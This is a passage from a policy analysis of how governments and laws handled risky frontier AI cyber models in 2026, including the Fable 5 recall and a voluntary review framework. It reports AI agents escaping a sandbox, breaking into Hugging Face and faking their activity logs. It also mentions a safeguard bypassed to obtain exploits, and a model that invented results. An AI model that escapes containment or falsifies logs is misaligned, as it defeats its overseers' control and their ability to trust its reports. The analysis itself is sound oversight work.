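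Graded forecasts are easier to check later. According to Intertek, the NCSC expected that by 2027, advanced attackers with the skill to adapt AI would find and exploit more zero-days. By the summer of 2026, a group that included two students was searching for zero-days with a commercial model. The forecast was right about the direction but may have been too narrow about who would be able to do this.

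On 27 August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter about a "limited window" to improve defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). The signatories predicted in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months.

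| | NCSC assessment | Five Eyes statement | Open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | One agency's analysts | Six agency heads | Mostly companies, including the main AI developers |
| Forecast | Judgements to 2027, with graded probabilities | Major change within months | Far more attacks within months |
| Evidence given | Kinds of source, but not the secret material | None | None |
| Main request | Better resilience | Basic security, done quickly | Basic security, more funding and wider access to AI tools |

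The letter makes more demands than the Five Eyes statement does. It calls on governments to pay for the defence of essential services and speed up trusted access programmes, and on AI companies to provide "significant funding" and hands-on help. But TechInformed points out that the letter sets no deadlines, binding requirements or funding amounts. Several signatories also sell the tools that the letter recommends. The advice may still be right, but a company would make a stronger case by promising a specific sum.

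Both warnings correctly predicted that capable models would spread quickly. By late October, attackers could download a model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Whether attacks have become "far more widespread" is harder to judge, because neither group said what it would count. More specific notices, such as the FBI's November warning about ARTEX, are easier to use.

### Senator Warner's account of Mythos

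On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of frontier models before release. The public first heard the claim second-hand, since Warner attributed it to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Social media users turned a quotation from Warner in *The Economist* into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise, in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, warned against taking Warner's words literally and regretted leaving out caveats. Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions",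 but presented this only as his judgement.

An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

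The claims that a test took place and that the model found flaws quickly therefore have reasonable support. Nobody has publicly confirmed that it broke into anything, let alone "almost all" classified systems. Mythos Preview has often found flaws it couldn't exploit, so finding flaws doesn't show that it broke in. The testers may also have given it an account or source code that an outside attacker would lack. Until someone publishes the test conditions, Warner's sentence is weak evidence for any decision about releasing the model.

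### What the law requires

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Power to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat of death or injury | No recall power |
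| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No recall power |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information, access to a model for testing, and measures to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and a refusal can lead to a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", so its formal powers may matter mainly as a threat.

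The code of practice details how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the code, a developer should make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and within two days if the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

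California's law relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and employees who assess critical risks get whistleblower protection, according to CalMatters (2025). Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

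The duty to report incidents has a large gap. O’Melveny, another law firm, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

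Under the first definition, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft until someone gets hurt, which would be too late for most of the people who needed the warning.

The law also failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. A state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody was killed or injured and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because it covers deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure exploit writing. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, but deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so the official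 may still have been right.

OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily and has since called for a stronger SB 53. The simplest improvement would be to require a report whenever a model breaks into someone else's system or an outsider obtains its weights, whether or not anyone is injured. Even then, the public would learn little directly, because reports go to the state of California, which will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027.

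New York's law sets a much shorter deadline for reporting, but the deadline applies only to incidents that the law covers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI says a report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use. The new office that administers the law can accept federal rules as a substitute for its own incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the White House has not published its framework for testing models before release.

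### Advertising and secrecy

Some critics suspect that misuse reports, like warnings, serve as advertising. One security consultant, quoted by The Stack, called Anthropic's 2025 report "90% Flex 10% Value". After the September 2026 report, a social media user quoted by The National (2026) complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic urged security teams to try AI for defence and mentioned how much Claude had helped with the investigation. But it also admitted that attackers had fooled Claude with a simple cover story and that Claude had invented results, which doesn't help Anthropic sell it. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount words such as "unprecedented" and to look for details that another company or a victim could contradict, but it isn't a good reason to ignore stolen data.

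Secrecy is the more serious problem. Companies have sound reasons to withhold victims' names and unpatched flaws, and attackers can change their network addresses once these are published. But sharing indicators of an attack, such as these addresses, only with partners leaves out small organisations, which often have the weakest defences. Anthropic's publication of indicators in 2026 shows that a company can release at least some of them after disrupting an attack.

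As with the security of model weights, an independent reviewer could publish a short finding on evidence that must stay private. For the 2025 campaign, the reviewer could have reported, without helping attackers, how many break-ins the records confirmed, how Anthropic calculated the 80% to 90% figure, and how strong the evidence was for a link to the Chinese state.

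## When a government intervenes in a release

No US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, but the government influenced several releases in 2026, mostly through ad hoc measures.

| Date | Government action | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Opposed wider access to Mythos Preview | Private objection | Anthropic widened access on 2 June |
| 2 June | Ordered a system of voluntary reviews | Executive order | Officials finished the framework by August |
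| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control letter | Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Request | About 20 approved customers at first |
| August | Briefed selected companies on the framework | Unpublished voluntary terms | Little public information about its use |

### The objection in April

In April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, for a total of roughly 120. The White House opposed the plan over security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the opposition on 29 April, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), and an unnamed official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

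Anthropic responded to the worry about its computing capacity by saying that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking with the government about adding more partners, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The worry had some basis, since Anthropic was short of capacity by June.

None of these reports mentions a legal order. The objection delayed the expansion by about five weeks at most. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, more than twice as many as it had planned to add in April.

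### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order the same day. In Section 3, the White House gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for cyber ability and a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models pass the threshold and become covered frontier models.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would be covered.
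3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order's 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. News reports often describe it instead as a period before public release.

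Every step is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Axios, David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, secured this approach to keep the largest companies from shaping the rules in their own favour. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so it didn't stop the Commerce Department from using another law ten days later.

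The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models will be covered, because the criteria are classified and the public can't comment on them. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give their models to the NSA, an American intelligence agency. The NSA is a sensible choice to judge cyber ability, since it knows how hostile states attack, but it would be reviewing tools it might want for its own hacking.

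### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and write one demonstration exploit.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing either model. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

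Officials gave several reasons. One told Axios that the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another told Politico that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours". Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

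Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that recalling models over findings this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. In later tests, it found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the finding was. More than 100 security experts made a similar argument in their open letter. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government may have had secret evidence, but it has not disclosed a specific threat.

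The administration's broader worry was more reasonable. If outsiders could get past a safeguard within three days of launch, someone might soon find a worse method. AISI's unfinished work on a jailbreak suggested as much. It also matters whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request to pause. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention such a request, so the only account of it comes from officials.

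#### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal basis plausible but notes that nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

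The legal argument depends on what Commerce was controlling:

- Model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.
- Some outputs, such as code for an attack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those outputs, but a ban on all foreign use is harder to justify.
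- Remote use is the weakest fit. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence use by people from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code. This weakens the argument Commerce could make that access is an export because it allows rivals to copy a model's abilities through distillation.

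A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied with the order and negotiated.

#### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. Restoring only Mythos 5 makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the models. A small group of approved defenders would have little reason to look for jailbreaks, while anyone could try to jailbreak Fable 5.

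The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. CAISI had tested the safeguards. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations.

Anthropic published its own list of commitments. Besides early access to its models and safeguards, staff and computing power, it promised to:

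- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- share its misuse reports before publishing them;
- take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws;
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These promises are more useful than the new classifier, which dealt with a minor technique. Early access could help the government find more serious problems in later models.

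But "coordinate" could mean anything from informing officials of a launch date to asking for their approval. Anthropic and Commerce negotiated the terms privately, so other companies have little guidance about what would satisfy the government.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one in charge of cyber policy and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

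OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it released the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers. According to the law firm Steptoe, the customers were not publicly listed and others had no way to apply. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but said it should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

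OpenAI probably gave the request more weight because Commerce had taken Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. Still, OpenAI's delay was short, and existing customers didn't lose a working product.

OpenAI acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially when people combined it with other tools. Limiting the number of customers wouldn't have prevented Sol's part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. A government review that covers only customer access can miss risks that arise inside the company.

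### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. The benchmark and threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but an official told The Next Web that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

Officials described the framework to selected companies on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Sources briefed on the meetings told Axios that:

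- it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly;
- officials from several offices take part in the review, which lasts up to 30 days;
- the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it;
- companies should submit a version as close to release as possible.

Testing a nearly finished version makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the reviewers find. Nolan takes the limit on employees to mean that a company's own staff would have less access during the review. This could reduce the risks of internal use, but the developer would need an exception for people working on safeguards.

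Open-weight models are exempt for now, though officials told companies that these models might be included later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The exemption spares small developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some don't know whether they could submit their own models voluntarily.

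Supporters of the secrecy point to national security and to the likelihood that the framework will change. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that the benchmark may need to be secret but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. He is right to distinguish the two, because publishing the test problems could help developers train models to score misleadingly well or badly. Knowing the deadlines and which offices are in charge would not help them do that.

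Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested the text under freedom-of-information law. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September a coalition from the left and right called for its publication. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

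#### Releases from September to December

The framework's effect on the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September and November is hard to judge from outside.

Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, but the timing of its release doesn't show that the framework delayed it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its August warning, which was long enough for most of a 30-day review. However, Axios reported that OpenAI itself had slowed the release to add safety tests, and OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention a government review.

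Anthropic had promised in June to give the government early access to its most capable models, so officials may well have tested Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Both companies could remove the uncertainty by stating in each system card whether and when the government reviewed the model, and whether anything changed as a result. This would not reveal the classified benchmark.

The government's own testers may also be publishing less. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause was short or incomplete.

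### Arguments over the government's power

The case for government intervention is that a developer profits from a release, while other people suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. The government also knows about threats and weaknesses that it can't describe to a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

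These are good reasons for the government to have some power to stop a release, but they don't show that it used that power well in June. The finding was minor, and Lutnick credited Anthropic's efforts with reducing the risk in his letter of 26 June. If the government also needed time to secure its own systems, it should have set a date or a condition for ending the ban.

Critics say the system amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that companies now need approval in practice, and that not even the administration seems to know what they must do to get it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the recall as an implicit threat to any company that declines a voluntary review.

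Events in June support this view. Officials said they used export controls after Anthropic refused their request, and OpenAI limited its launch after it also received a request. But the evidence for a continuing licence requirement is weaker, because outsiders don't know whether any company has released a covered model without review since August. According to Just Security, a mandatory system would need authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block one without it. An informal request is much harder to challenge in court, which is a reason to worry more about the informal system.

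Some also suspect that the government singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over the military's use of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that the defence secretary celebrated the June order. A California court found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

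The best evidence of selective treatment is that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. But the government also restricted GPT-5.6, made by a rival of Anthropic that had better relations with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the administration, couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were extreme about national security. The record supports either explanation, and perhaps both. Written criteria for restricting releases would make it much easier to tell.

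The order also treated allies the same as hostile states. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* describes foreign fears that the United States could use a "kill switch" on technology other countries depend on, fears the newsletter traces to the June restriction. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

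Allies were still harmed after Fable 5 returned, because Mythos 5 initially came back only for approved US organisations and Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that when the government finished its framework, it was still unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners. An attack on software that several countries use can spread to the United States, so excluding foreign defenders can make Americans less safe too.

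Nationality is a poor measure of security, because a well-protected British bank may be a safer partner than a careless American contractor. Officials might answer that access is harder to secure when there are more users, and the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April supports that point.

### Reviewing before release or recalling afterwards

| | Review before release | Recall after release |
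|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Planned tests of a model that few people have used | Findings from many users, including new jailbreaks |
| Harm before action | None from customers, but internal use and theft remain risks | Anything that happens before the recall |
| Main cost | Everyone waits, including defenders | Customers suddenly lose a tool they rely on |
| Open weights | Can prevent publication | Cannot recover copies |
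| Risk of abuse | Officials can delay a model quietly | Officials can punish a company suddenly |

Reviewing every model before release can cause more total delay than recalling one afterward. Suppose developers finish ten frontier models in a year and the government reviews each for 30 days. If the developers do nothing else in the meantime, the reviews add 300 days of delay across the ten models. If the government instead recalls one of the ten for 18 days, as it did with Fable 5, customers lose 18 days of use.

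Recalling a model for a day is more disruptive than delaying its release by a day, because people have already built the model into their work. A model could also cause serious damage before anyone recalls it. Reviewing models while their developers finish their own tests would reduce the delay that government review adds, though officials would then have to check the final version as well.

Reviewing a model before release can't replace the ability to recall it afterwards. Anthropic says that the US government and AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon found a new weakness within days. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the government could review only large increases in ability and keep a narrow emergency power for problems the review misses.

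For open-weight models, the emphasis should instead be on review before release, because a recall comes too late. The present framework exempts these models from such review. A mandatory review of every open model would burden small developers for little benefit, but the government could require it only for models that reach a new level of exploit-writing ability. It would still have no control over Chinese developers' releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more generally that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

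### What a fair procedure would need

The Atlantic Council recommends public criteria, written findings and an automatic expiry date for emergency orders. It also recommends that CAISI assess the evidence before Commerce restricts a model. The public could more easily question an assessment by a civilian body, but CAISI is short of money and would need more staff. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership.

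A fair procedure would have at least these parts:

- Published criteria: Developers know which abilities trigger a review and how serious a finding must be to justify a recall. The detailed tests can stay secret, and an agreed severity scale for jailbreaks could help set the level.
- A written finding: Officials identify the danger and compare the model with others already available. They give the developer enough detail to respond, and use cleared reviewers for secret evidence.
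- Time to respond: The developer has a stated period to fix the problem. In an emergency, officials can act first and hear the company immediately afterwards.
- The narrowest sufficient measure: Officials consider blocking one ability or limiting some users before they take a whole model offline. For Fable 5, Anthropic might have sent all cyber requests to a weaker model while it repaired the classifier.
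- Equal treatment: The same evidence leads to the same response for every company, including those that the government buys from or is suing. Published decisions would let outsiders check this.
- Protection for defenders: An order lets vetted defenders keep access where this is safe, with the same security requirements for American and allied organisations.
- Outside oversight: Congress receives the finding within 48 hours, as the Atlantic Council proposes, and the developer can appeal quickly to a court. Informal requests to delay a launch also go on the record.
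- An end date: The order expires after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence. This limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 order, which lasted 18 days, so a court should be able to end an unjustified order sooner.

Companies also need some assurance that reporting a problem won't automatically lead to a ban. Otherwise, they have a reason to look less carefully or share less. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. Officials could also respond more mildly when a company promptly reports and fixes a problem, while keeping the power to act when the danger is severe.
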